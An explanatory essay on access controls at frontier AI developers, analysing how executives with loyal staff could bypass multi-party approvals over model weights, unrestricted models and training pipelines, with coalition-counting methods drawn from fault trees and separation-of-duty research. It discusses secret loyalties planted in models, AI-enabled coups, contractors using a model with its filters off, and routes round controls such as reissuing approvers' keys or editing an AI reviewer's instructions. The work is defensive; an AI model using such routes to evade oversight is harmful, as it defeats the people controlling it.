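# Designing access controls that no small group loyal to one leader can bypass

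## The threat from a leader with loyal subordinates

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or run something. Its simplest form is a list of who has permission, such as the twelve engineers who may open a storage system. For the most sensitive actions, many organisations also require someone other than the requester to agree first, as banks do with large transfers. An approver is a person or body whose consent the system requires before an action can go ahead, and the approval rule states which sets of approvers are enough. A common approval rule is a threshold, written "k of n", which lets any k members of a group of n permit the action. For example, a threshold of 2 of 6 requires any two engineers from a team of six to agree.

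Separation of duty means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person holds every permission it needs. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another releases it. Multi-party authorization is the technical enforcement of a rule that two or more people must approve an action. A rule in the staff handbook works only if people follow it, whereas a system with multi-party authorization blocks the action until the approvals arrive. Multi-party authorization with two people is also called dual authorization or the two-person rule.

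Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, need these controls on several things. The first is the model weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The second is any unrestricted model, a version trained or configured without the usual refusals of harmful requests. The third is the training pipeline, which consists of the data, code and computing equipment that produce the next model. Someone who tampers with it can change how that model behaves for everyone who later uses it. The fourth is the logs, the records of who did what, because someone who can edit them or switch them off can hide tampering with everything else.

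*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers use their most advanced systems internally first, that these internal versions may have different safeguards from the public ones, and that some people inside the company have privileged access to them. One of the paper's two main concerns is that a company, or people within it, could accumulate power without outsiders detecting it. The paper proposes tiered rules on who may use such systems and for what, supervised and enforced by two dedicated oversight bodies.

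### Two approvals, one boss

Suppose a company requires any two of six engineers to approve a copy of its model weights, and one of the six wants to copy the weights and sell them. The rule works well in this case because the engineer can get the second approval only by deceiving or bribing a colleague, who can refuse and report the attempt.

Insiders with little authority sometimes reach things they should not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The access lasted several weeks in all, until an outside tip reached Anthropic, which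 contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors had bypassed a control, but they had no authority over the people who ran it and could not keep the access open once the company knew.

Unlike the thief, a vice-president who manages four of the six engineers does not need to bribe anybody. Messaging two subordinates to ask them to approve a copy for an urgent internal project will probably be enough, and the system will record two valid approvals from two authorised people. The subordinates may think the request is legitimate, since managers often make legitimate requests, or they may have doubts but judge that their manager knows more than they do. A few may be personally devoted. These motives make little difference to the design of the control, so "loyal" can cover anyone who will approve because the leader asks.

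Suppose, for illustration, that an approver wrongly consents to an improper request one time in a hundred. If two approvers judge independently, both wrongly consent only one time in ten thousand. This hundredfold reduction depends on their independence. If both approvers do what the same manager tells them, the second approval adds almost nothing. The chance of failure is then roughly the chance that subordinates obey an instruction that looks routine, which may be close to 100%.

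A leader can obtain an approval by ordering a subordinate to give it, by dismissing a reluctant approver and appointing a willing one, or by using control of the system that issues passwords and security keys to act in an approver's name. Several approvers are under common control when one person or body can direct, replace or impersonate them. Common control often follows the reporting line, the chain of managers who can direct, promote or dismiss a person, but an administrator with no subordinates may also have it by being able to reset everyone's credentials.

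Raising the threshold helps only if it exceeds the number of approvers who report to the leader. With four of the six engineers under the vice-president, those four can still meet a threshold of 3 of 6 or 4 of 6 by themselves. At 5 of 6, the vice-president has to win over one engineer who works for another manager. A rule requiring just two approvals, one of them from the two engineers outside the vice-president's line, achieves the same with far less trouble. The useful measure is therefore the number of outsiders needed, meaning the fewest people beyond a leader's own subordinates whom the leader must win over to defeat the control. This number is zero for the 4 of 6 rule and one for the rule with two approvals from separate lines. For a chief executive to whom all six engineers ultimately report, it is zero under all of these rules.

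### Why the top of the company matters most

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that executives are a cause for concern. Even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do this work would remove that check, and someone with exclusive control of enough of it could try to seize a state with very few human allies. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are best placed to get such control.

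The three authors are concerned with two kinds of abuse inside a developer. One is using an unrestricted model for purposes that the ordinary version would refuse. The other is inserting a secret loyalty, a hidden objective that makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve its users or the law. For both, they consider insiders "the most significant threat", especially senior executives, who might have the necessary permissions or might demand them. The ability to demand permissions is important to this argument because an executive can ask for one and give a business reason, while an engineer would have to steal it. The authors conclude that security measures must hold against even the most senior insiders. They mention foreign hackers as a further risk.

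They therefore suggest that a developer could require permission from several parties for access to unrestricted models, or allow access only through an interface that logs and monitors use. Better still, the developer could avoid training such models at all. Against secret loyalties, they propose separation of duty, with different teams responsible for different parts of development, and more than one reviewer for all the code that goes into a model. They want different human teams to control different stages even after AI can do all the development work. This fits their wider argument that a leader who replaces employees with obedient AI systems also removes the people who might have refused. They also propose storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that people can check later that nobody has altered the model.

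The argument, written in April 2025, rests on reasoning about who holds which permissions, applied to AI far more capable than any that existed then. A reader can doubt the ranking, since a foreign intelligence service has resources that no executive can match, and still accept the narrower claim that a control built to stop thieves leaves the executive's route open. That claim is enough to justify the design work, and the vice-president example supports it without any assumption about coups.

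The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its remedies. Technical staff constantly fine-tune models, meaning that they train a finished model a little further for some purpose, and any fine-tuning could produce a model that no longer follows its rules. Restricting access to the official unrestricted model therefore does not cover the unofficial ones. Many of the measures would slow research, and a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. The paper gives two replies to this last objection. Some would-be abusers are opportunists, who would take an easy opening but would not dismantle a working safeguard to create one. Well-justified controls that impose little burden are also harder to abolish, because the leader has no good excuse. Both points seem right, but neither helps much against a determined chief executive who can plausibly claim that the controls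 hurt productivity.

The proposal also has a gap. A company can satisfy the letter of separation of duty by dividing training, code review and release among three teams with three managers, even if all three managers report to the same executive.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who misuses the company's AI with the help of a few compliant staff. It notes that better security would have applied separation of duties and multi-party authorization to the chief executive too.

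### What developers and standards ask for now

At least one frontier AI developer already uses two-person controls. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "two-party authorization systems" among the measures it had introduced under its ASL-3 standard, a tier of protections for more dangerous models. The stated purpose of those security measures was to protect model weights against non-state attackers, which is the lone-thief problem or close to it.

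Anthropic's later policy covers more senior staff. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, lists safeguards for several capability thresholds, one of which is AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. At that threshold, the policy recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the greatest access would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument would have to cover unauthorised changes to models and internal tools with looser restrictions than the public products. It would probably require controls on staff "up to and including the company's CEO", along with the most privileged technical employees.

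This recommendation names the right person, but it has two limits. It is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic lists separately from its own plans and says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It also leaves the means open, mentioning compartmentalization and "controls and/or monitoring". An approval rule stops an action until people consent, whereas monitoring produces a warning, possibly after the fact, and the value of that warning depends on how independent its recipient is.

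Anthropic's plan emphasises monitoring. As of 19 October 2026, its Frontier Safety Roadmap aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of all the company's critical AI development work and to use AI to analyse them for security threats and concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic's policy describes roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments. These records would make it much harder for an executive to hide misuse, provided the executive cannot edit them or decide who reads the alerts.

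*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public text on dual authorization for AI companies. It drafts requirements for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the best-resourced state operations. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years, with up to a billion dollars and the support of a state. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers, and published version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026.

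The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's control on dual authorization requires two authorised people to approve any command the organisation has marked as privileged. Its guidance suggests rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion, and warns organisations to consider cases where safety requires an immediate response. Thiergart and colleagues add that, for operations on model weights, at least one participant must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels for staff. People at that level have given an extensive personal disclosure modelled on the US government's clearance form. They and their references have been interviewed, and they are screened again every 13 months. The draft calls for technical enforcement, either by splitting a cryptographic secret between people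 or by using a multi-party approval system.

The custodian condition improves on a bare threshold because it governs who approves as well as how many. But it relies on vetting, which looks for signs that a person is unreliable or open to foreign pressure, and an employee who does whatever the chief executive asks may pass easily. The control does not require the custodian and the second approver to have different managers. Rotation disrupts collusion between two colleagues, but it does not hinder a manager whose subordinates fill every place in the rota. A chief executive could also normally direct the chief security officer or site security manager who certifies that a secure facility meets the draft's requirements.

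These points don't fault the draft on its own terms, because a foreign spy service and a chief executive pose different problems. A spy service has to place or recruit people one at a time, so requiring a second vetted approver roughly doubles its work. That requirement is less of an obstacle to a chief executive, who already employs the approvers.

The people who write the approval rule are a further weakness. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) described a generic frontier developer using published safety frameworks, related company documents and enacted regulation, then checked the description for missing parts. They found fairly detailed accounts of enforcement, including access controls, restrictions on commands and code review, but could not find who writes the access policy being enforced. An executive who can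 rewrite that policy does not need to persuade any approver, because they can reduce the number of required approvals from two to one.

The SL5 draft's dual-authorization control does not require approvers from different reporting lines. Anthropic's recommendation on insiders extends to the chief executive but does not specify who should approve what. Forethought's call for different teams comes closer, but it does not require different reporting lines either. These omissions are weak evidence about private practice, because a developer could already have such a rule and good reasons not to publish it. Anthropic has redacted parts of its roadmap to avoid informing attackers about its current protections, though it shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps to govern it. Carlucci and colleagues also caution that a function missing from the public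 record may exist inside the company.

Counting the required approvers is a poor way to judge whether an access control can stop a leader with loyal subordinates. A better test is to take a particular leader and a particular action, and find the smallest group of people who could together get the action approved or bypass the control. The leader can instruct some members of that group. Others report to a different executive, work for an outside evaluator, or sit on a board that the leader does not control, so the leader would have to persuade them and risk one of them revealing the plan. The question for designers is who these other people are.

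## Listing every group that can defeat a control

A designer first needs a list of the groups that could defeat the control, regardless of whom their members report to. The list shows whom a leader would have to win over. A bypass coalition is a set of people who together can defeat the control, whether by approving a request they should refuse or by going around the approval system. The coalition is minimal if it fails when any one member drops out.

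A fictional AI developer keeps an unrestricted model for safety testing. It has nine approvers, three each in research, security, and legal and compliance, and any three of the nine can grant someone access. Software called the gate checks for the three approvals and then opens a connection to the model. Four platform engineers maintain the gate, and any two can change its code, because one writes the change and another reviews it. Two on-call engineers deal with outages, and either can open emergency access alone. Nobody holds more than one of these roles, so the example involves 15 people.

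### From an action to a list of coalitions

The procedure starts with naming the protected action in a way that covers every means of achieving it. For example, "gaining the ability to send prompts to the unrestricted model" is a better name than "getting a request through the approval system", because someone who rewrites the approval system never makes a request.

The next step is to list every path to that action. The fictional developer has three: collecting approvals, changing the gate and opening emergency access. A real list would be longer. For example, an administrator might be able to reset the approvers' passwords, or a technician might have physical access to the machines that store the model. The example leaves these out to keep the numbers small.

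The designer then writes each path as a set of people who must act:

| Path to the model | Who must act | Number of coalitions | Members in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect approvals | Any 3 of 9 approvers | 84 | 3 |
| Change the gate | Any 2 of 4 platform engineers | 6 | 2 |
| Open emergency access | Either of 2 on-call engineers | 2 | 1 |

The fourth step combines the paths with AND and OR. AND joins people who must all act, and OR joins alternatives. A threshold is shorthand for a combination of both. For example, 3 of 9 means approvers 1 AND 2 AND 3, OR approvers 1 AND 2 AND 4, and so on for all 84 trios. The three paths are alternatives, so OR joins them and their coalitions add up to 92. If the on-call engineers also needed a platform engineer to confirm each emergency, AND would join those two groups, and the emergency path would have 2 × 4 = 8 coalitions of two people.

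Finally, the designer deletes every set that contains a smaller set on the list. This example has none to delete, because nobody has two roles. If one of the nine approvers were also an on-call engineer, that person could reach the model alone. Deleting the 28 redundant trios that include this person would shorten the list from 92 coalitions to 64. The company would be no safer, so the length of the list is a poor measure of security, and the size of the smallest coalition is more informative.

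Deleting the larger sets loses no information, because adding people never makes a coalition weaker. If two platform engineers can change the gate, the same two and a lawyer can change it too, since the lawyer doesn't have to do anything. Mathematicians call this property monotonicity. Wang and Li (2007), in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, use it to shorten their search. If a group of users holds every permission a task needs, any larger group that includes them does too, so a checker can skip the larger groups.

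Listing only the minimal coalitions saves a lot of work. Fifteen people can form 32,768 groups, counting the empty one. Of these, 32,538 can reach the model, and the 92 minimal coalitions account for all 32,538. The number of groups grows just as fast in real systems. Stellar is a payment network in which groups of computers confirm transactions by agreeing on them. According to *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019), six organisations ran the 20 computers at its core, and 114,688 groups of those computers were large enough to reach agreement.

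A larger conspiracy may well be more likely to leak, but monotonicity concerns only what a group can do, not how its members behave. Rules about who may take part can break monotonicity, however. Wang and Li give the example of a task that needs at least two people, all of them accountants. Two accountants satisfy this rule, but two accountants and a clerk do not. Wang and Li therefore ask whether a group contains a smaller group that satisfies the rule. This test also works for bypass coalitions, because conspirators can choose which of them submits the approvals.

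### Bringing the other paths under the approval rule

The smallest coalition in the example is a single on-call engineer, who can get the model without any approvals. The 3 of 9 rule therefore adds no protection against a leader who can persuade or instruct one of these engineers. Raising the threshold to 5 of 9 would slow down every honest request without making the smallest coalition any larger.

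Applying the approval rule to the other paths helps. If opening emergency access also needs three of the nine approvers, each coalition on that path grows to four people. Three of them could have granted access anyway, so the deletion step removes the coalition. This leaves 90 coalitions, the smallest of which are the pairs of platform engineers. If changing the gate also needs three approvers, those pairs grow to groups of five and are removed for the same reason. Only the 84 trios of approvers remain, so the smallest coalition now has three people, although the company has not changed its approval threshold.

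Both repairs are necessary. If a company fixed the gate but left emergency access unchanged, one person could still defeat the control, even though fixing the gate is probably the harder engineering work.

The figure of three also depends on how the company enforces the new requirement. If two platform engineers can edit the code that checks for approvals on gate changes, they can remove the check and then change the gate, so the six pairs go back on the list. Anyone who can rewrite the approval rule or appoint new approvers can also get around the control. Changes to the control therefore have to be approved under the control itself, and so do changes to this requirement.

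AI agents make it harder to identify who must act to defeat a control. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no direct access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. Agents that exchange messages or files can also combine permissions that look harmless individually, so reviewing each permission separately may miss the danger. Suppose the fictional developer lets an AI reviewer supply one of the two approvals for a gate change, and any platform engineer can edit the reviewer's instructions. Each of the four engineers can then change the gate alone, so four individuals replace the six pairs on the list. The list should count an agent's approval as the approval of whoever can direct the agent.

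Parisel goes further and assumes that any communication channel between two agents may carry influence in both directions, because a reply can contain hidden instructions for the sender. This will list some coalitions that could never work in practice. For a control on an unrestricted model, listing too many coalitions seems better than missing some, because a designer can examine a doubtful coalition and remove it, but no one will examine one that was left out.

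No calculation can show that the list of paths is complete. Adding a forgotten path can shrink the smallest coalition but never enlarge it, so the procedure gives an upper limit on that coalition's size. After both repairs, the fictional developer knows that the smallest group able to defeat its control has at most three people.

### Cut sets in fault trees

Safety engineers have long used the same method on machinery. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, such as the failure of a cooling system, back through AND and OR gates to the faults that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that causes the event, but would not if any one of them were absent. It corresponds exactly to a minimal bypass coalition, with faults in place of people.

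*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing more numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A company that lists the groups that can bypass its controls may be just as unhappy with the result.

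Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, work through a hypothetical fire protection system. It fails if both smoke sensors fail, if there is no water, if the sprinkler nozzles are blocked, or if the sprinklers do not trigger. The sprinklers have an automatic trigger and a remote one, and the remote trigger stops working if the communications channel breaks down or a cyber attack makes it unavailable. The tree therefore has five minimal cut sets:

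- both sensors
- the water supply
- the nozzles
- the automatic trigger and the communications channel
- the automatic trigger and a cyber attack

Barrère and Hankin then give each fault a probability and look for the most likely cut set. The sensors fail with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.02. Blocked nozzles have a probability of 0.002 and a missing water supply 0.001. The most likely cause of failure is therefore the pair of sensor faults, even though either of the other two faults could disable the system alone.

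Two platform engineers who are old friends may be more likely to defeat a control together than one conscientious on-call engineer is to defeat it alone. The size of the smallest group that can defeat a control is still a good first measure because it needs no guesses about character, but a designer who has reason to distrust particular people should not rely on it alone. Multiplying each member's probability of taking part to get the group's probability also assumes that the members act independently, which approvers with the same manager don't.

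Barrère and Hankin's program handles trees with thousands of elements in seconds, partly because it looks only for the most likely cut set instead of listing them all. A designer could use the same approach to find which outsiders a leader would need to defeat a control. If the designer assigns a probability of 1 to everyone who reports to the leader, and the same lower probability to everyone else, the most likely coalition is the one with the fewest outsiders.

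### Blocking groups

Barrère and Hankin also turn the fault tree into a success tree by replacing each fault with its absence and swapping the ANDs and ORs. The new tree gives the combinations of working parts that keep the system running. The same swap turns a list of coalitions into a list of blocking groups, which are sets of people whose refusal or absence is enough to prevent the action. A blocking group must contain at least one member of every coalition, including those that use other paths to the action, since any coalition it misses can go ahead without it. Mathematicians call the collection of minimal blocking groups the dual of the original list.

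*The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from networks like Stellar that is small enough to work out by hand. Five computers, numbered 0 to 4, can reach agreement through either 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 3 and 4. Computer 0 belongs to both groups, so it can block any agreement on its own. Without computer 0, blocking agreement takes one other computer from each group, such as 1 and 3, and there are four such pairs.

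A plain threshold doesn't require a list. Florian and colleagues show that a minimal blocking group for a threshold of k of n has n − k + 1 members. Under the 3 of 9 rule that is seven, because six refusals would still leave three willing approvers. Blocking a gate change takes three of the four platform engineers, and blocking emergency access takes both on-call engineers. In the original design, the company therefore needs 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 of the 15 people to refuse before it can be certain that nobody can misuse the model. After both repairs, it needs any seven of the nine approvers to refuse.

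The repairs also make honest work easier to block. If seven approvers are ill or asleep, nobody can open the repaired gate, whereas an on-call engineer could still open the original one. Florian and colleagues add that a blocking group can refuse selectively. In a payment network, it could stop particular accounts' transactions and let the rest through. Seven approvers could likewise block only one research team's requests.

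Blocking groups also provide a quick way to check whether a control stops a particular leader. A leader can complete a bypass coalition without outside help exactly when the people outside the leader's influence do not contain a blocking group. If the head of research can instruct the three research approvers, the six remaining approvers are one too few to form a blocking group. The head of research can therefore bypass the repaired control, whose smallest bypass coalition has three members.

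### Separation of duty as a formal policy

Computer scientists reached the same problem by studying permissions. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, first published in 2004, defines separation of duty precisely. A static separation-of-duty policy consists of the n permissions that a task needs and a number k, from two to n. An organisation complies if no group of fewer than k users holds all n permissions between them, so every bypass coalition has at least k members. The policy is static because it concerns who holds which permissions, and a checker can apply it before anyone starts the task.

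Their example is buying goods, which takes four permissions: to place the order, record the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment. The company's policy is that every purchase must require at least three people. Alice works in the warehouse and finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they can, which violates the policy. Nobody would see this by looking at Alice's and Bob's permissions separately.

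The definition applies to one path at a time. A path that needs a single permission, such as opening emergency access, cannot have a policy of this kind, because k cannot be larger than n. Wang and Li prove more generally that an organisation can satisfy a policy only if the task has at least as many permissions as the policy requires people. Giving the emergency permission to different staff therefore cannot raise its smallest coalition above one. The company has to split the permission so that one person requests emergency access and others grant it. Three approvals under the 3 of 9 rule are three uses of the same permission, so the system must also verify that they came from three different people.

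Li and colleagues assume in their definition that having one permission never leads to having another. This simplification matters more when the adversary is a leader. A platform engineer who can edit the gate can gain other permissions, as can an administrator who can reset passwords, so a designer has to add such paths by hand.

The definition also considers only the permissions people hold at a single moment. Li and colleagues imagine that Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. A manager who can reassign staff could arrange this deliberately. Li and colleagues suggest removing unfinished tasks from the system when someone's permissions change, or recording who did what on each one.

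### Why the check is hard

Li and colleagues prove that checking whether an organisation complies with a static separation-of-duty policy is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly, and "complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Someone can show that the organisation does not comply by naming Alice and Bob and adding up their permissions. Showing that it does comply means ruling out every group of fewer than k people, and no known shortcut always works.

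The proof relies on an older problem called set covering. Given a collection of sets, the problem is to decide whether some fixed number of them, say five, together contain every item on a list. Li and colleagues turn each item into a permission and each set into a person who holds those permissions. Five sets cover the list exactly when five people can complete the task, which would violate a policy that requires six. A fast method for checking every policy would therefore also solve every set covering problem quickly.

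In practice, companies use a simpler method. Most large systems attach permissions to roles, such as "warehouse" or "finance", and assign those roles to people. An administrator can declare two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. This rule is quick to check because when someone joins the finance team, the system looks only at that person's other roles.

Li and colleagues insist that mutually exclusive roles are only a means to separation of duty. If a single role carries all the permissions for a task, no exclusion between roles can stop someone with that role from completing the task alone. A set of exclusions that works may also fail when an administrator gives a role a new permission. Deciding whether a set of exclusions guarantees a policy is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where each exclusion covers two roles and the policy requires only that nobody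 complete the task alone.

Exclusions can also forbid arrangements that satisfy the policy. Suppose that a task needs four roles (engineering, warehouse, accounting and finance) and the policy requires three people. A company can enforce this by letting nobody hold two of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles. But that also forbids an arrangement where one person covers the warehouse and accounting, a second covers finance and a third covers engineering, even though the task would still need three people. Li and colleagues prove that exclusions can match a policy exactly only when it requires two people or as many people as there are roles. A company that wants three people for a task with four or more roles therefore has to accept some needless restrictions or check the policy directly.

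### Checking a whole company

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and most of the difficulty comes from large values of k, the minimum number of people the control must require. If k is two, a computer only has to check whether any employee holds every permission. If k is three, it has to check whether any pair does between them. Li and colleagues mention a European bank with about 40,000 users, which makes about 800 million pairs, a manageable number for a modern computer. But a company of 1,000 people that sets k to six has to rule out about eight trillion groups of five.

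*The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (Bergé, Crampton and colleagues, 2016) explains why many related problems are easier than their worst case suggests. A problem that is hard in general can still be feasible if its difficulty grows steeply with only one quantity and that quantity is small. The paper cites a loan-approval process with 13 steps and five roles, which would normally have far more users than either. The same should hold for controls on AI models, since few companies would require as many as six signatures.

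Discarding irrelevant people before starting also helps. Wang and Li first remove every user who holds none of the task's permissions, then anyone whom another user can replace in every coalition. In one of their examples, this reduces five users to two. For the fictional developer, discarding everyone without a path leaves 15 people, who form 3,003 groups of five. If the same step leaves several hundred people at a real company, the company should probably withdraw some permissions before it calculates anything.

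Wang and Li timed their program on an ordinary desktop computer of the period. For a task with ten permissions, it took 1.0 seconds with 10 users, 5.8 seconds with 20 and 97.7 seconds with 40. The policies tested were more complicated than a head count because they also specified who had to take part. With 40 users and a policy that the organisation was violating, the program finished in 5.7 seconds, presumably because it could stop at the first violation. Wang and Li acknowledge that the program scales poorly. But a company needs to repeat the check only when permissions change, so a minute and a half is tolerable.

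A company with more relevant people than this can instead check whether a set of exclusions guarantees a policy. Li and colleagues show how to translate that question into a standard logic problem, for which very good software exists. The size of the problem depends on the number of roles, so the bank would be working with 1,300 roles instead of 40,000 users. The company would need to repeat the check only when it changes what a role can do or adds a link between roles, not every time it hires someone.

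Listing all the blocking groups can be harder than listing the coalitions. Murakami and Uno (2011), in *Efficient Algorithms for Dualizing Large-Scale Hypergraphs*, developed methods that work quickly on inputs too large for earlier programs. However, Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa (2026), in *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, proved that no method can always produce the list in time polynomial in the combined length of the input and the output. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. This limit matters for irregular collections of coalitions. For threshold rules, subtraction is enough to find the blocking groups, which is a practical reason to keep approval rules simple.

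A frontier developer could therefore carry out the whole procedure for its most sensitive actions, and the hardest part would be finding the paths. The procedure would still count individuals, so Alice and Bob would count as two people even if both report to the same manager.

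## Choosing approvers who do not answer to the same leader

Any three of the nine approvers can defeat the fictional developer's repaired control, and six of the nine, three in research and three in security, answer to the chief executive through their heads of department. The other three, in legal and compliance, answer to a general counsel, the company's senior lawyer, whom a committee of the board appoints and can dismiss.

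The chief executive needs three approvals from a pool of six subordinates and three legal staff. Of the 84 possible trios, 20 consist entirely of subordinates, and the other 64 include at least one member of the legal staff. A chief executive who wants to abuse the system can choose one of the 20 and get every approval from subordinates, even if all the legal staff are incorruptible.

### Testing each seat

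The organisation chart is only the first thing to check. Besides instructing, replacing or impersonating an approver, a leader can give an honest one a false account of the request. A designer can look for all of these by asking the same questions about every approver's seat, meaning the position regardless of who fills it. Here are the answers for a legal approver at the fictional developer:

| Question | Answer | What the chief executive could do |
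|---|---|---|
| Who appoints, promotes and can dismiss the approver? | The general counsel, under the board committee | Nothing directly |
| Who pays the approver? | The company, from a budget the chief executive proposes | Cut the whole department's budget |
| Who runs the device or server that holds the approver's key? | The IT department, which answers to the chief executive | Have IT issue a new key and approve in the lawyer's name |
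| Who supplies the information the decision rests on? | The team that wants access | Have the team describe the work as a routine test |

Protecting the three lawyers from dismissal does not make their approvals independent if the IT department can issue a new security key for any employee. The chief executive can tell someone in IT to approve requests as all three lawyers. All nine approvals are then under the chief executive's control, so no outsider is needed even if the company requires 9 of 9. A fairly cheap fix is to have legal approvers register their own hardware keys in person and let only someone who answers to the board committee replace a lost one. The server that checks the keys needs the same protection.

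Pay is harder to judge, because if a company salary alone counted as control, no employee would be independent. Whether the executive can change a particular approver's pay matters more. An executive who sets one approver's bonus can quietly punish a refusal, but would have to explain to the board committee why they cut a whole department's budget.

Impersonating an approver may take minutes and leave no witness. Replacing one takes longer, and the person who leaves may talk. Arbitrum, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, slows replacement further by staggering elections to its security council. According to OpenZeppelin's *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, holders of the network's tokens elect the 12 members, and any nine can change the network's software immediately. Only six seats are up for election every six months. Someone who controlled all six winners would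 still need three of the other six members, unless they could also force sitting members out.

OpenZeppelin, a security company that sits on the council, recommends members who are impartial, trustworthy and technically competent. It warns that identity checks cannot show whether a member acts independently, since someone with genuine papers may be acting for somebody else. An organisation that holds a seat may also come under new management and no longer deserve the trust it had before. An AI company that vets its approvers only when it appoints them would miss both problems.

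The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, illustrates why approvers' sources of information matter. OpenZeppelin, writing before Bybit had published a full account, reports the common view that the attackers had compromised the computer of a developer who worked on the wallet software. OpenZeppelin concludes that people who sign transactions must be able to work out what they are signing without relying on tools hosted by a third party.

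A lawyer who approves "access for safety testing" based on the requesting team's own summary is in a similar position to the Bybit signers. The lawyer is free to refuse, so they are not under common control, but a leader with a good cover story does not have to win them over. A designer can count how many outsiders the leader must win over, first treating such approvers as outsiders and then as subordinates. If the count drops from one to zero, the control depends on somebody spotting a false request, and giving the lawyers direct access to the logs would help more than appointing another lawyer.

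### Merging approvers and counting again

Once the designer knows who controls each seat, they can redo the count mechanically. They start from the list of minimal bypass coalitions and replace each approver with whoever controls them. Suppose that the fictional developer has fixed the problem with the keys. The 20 trios of the chief executive's subordinates all become "chief executive", the 63 mixed trios become "chief executive and general counsel", and the last trio becomes "general counsel". Deleting every set that contains a smaller one leaves only the chief executive alone and the general counsel alone, so either of them can bypass a control that appeared to need three conspirators.

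The designer should merge the outsiders too, because a leader who wins over a manager may get the manager's whole team. On this basis, the number of outsiders needed for three different leaders is:

| Approval rule | Head of research | Chief executive | General counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 of 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 of 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The chief executive needs no outside approvals until the threshold reaches 7 of 9. Raising it to 9 of 9 adds no protection, because the general counsel can still deliver all three legal approvals, and it lets any one absent approver hold up the work. If the three lawyers had separate managers outside the chief executive's line, 9 of 9 would force the chief executive to win over three people. Outside approvers therefore have to be independent of one another as well as of the leader.

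Researchers who study payment networks regroup computers in much the same way. One organisation in the Stellar network may run several computers, so counting computers overstates how many parties would have to conspire. Florian and colleagues took daily snapshots of Stellar from July 2019 to July 2020 and worked out which groups of computers could halt or split the network. They then merged the computers that belonged to the same organisation. Merging them earlier would have lost the number of computers each organisation contributes, which matters because thresholds are set in numbers of computers. By February 2020, the network's core consisted of seven organisations.

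Florian and colleagues note that grouping computers by country or internet provider reveals other threats. In a snapshot from November 2020, one large cloud host formed a blocking group by itself. *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System* (2021) found a similar weakness in a smaller payment network. Each of its ten computers needed agreement from at least seven of the other nine, so three computers could block a payment. But Microsoft hosted enough of them to block payments alone, and enough were in the Netherlands for that country to do the same. Microsoft also formed a splitting set, a group that can make two parts of the network record conflicting results.

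An AI company should likewise repeat the count for each kind of control over approvers. Grouping approvers by manager shows what an executive could do. Grouping them by cloud account or identity system shows what an administrator could do, and grouping them by country shows what a government with courts and police could do.

### The collapse of Multichain

Multi-party computation divides a signing key among several computers so that no single one holds all of it, but this does not provide multi-party authorization if one person controls all the computers. Multichain, a bridge that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains, protected its funds this way. In July 2023, the company disclosed that all its key-holding computers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, who went by the name Zhaojun.

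Chinese police detained Zhaojun on 21 May and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. According to the team's account in Blockworks' *Multichain*, his family then apparently used information from his home computer to get into the cloud account, and let the company's engineers in only to fix specific technical faults.

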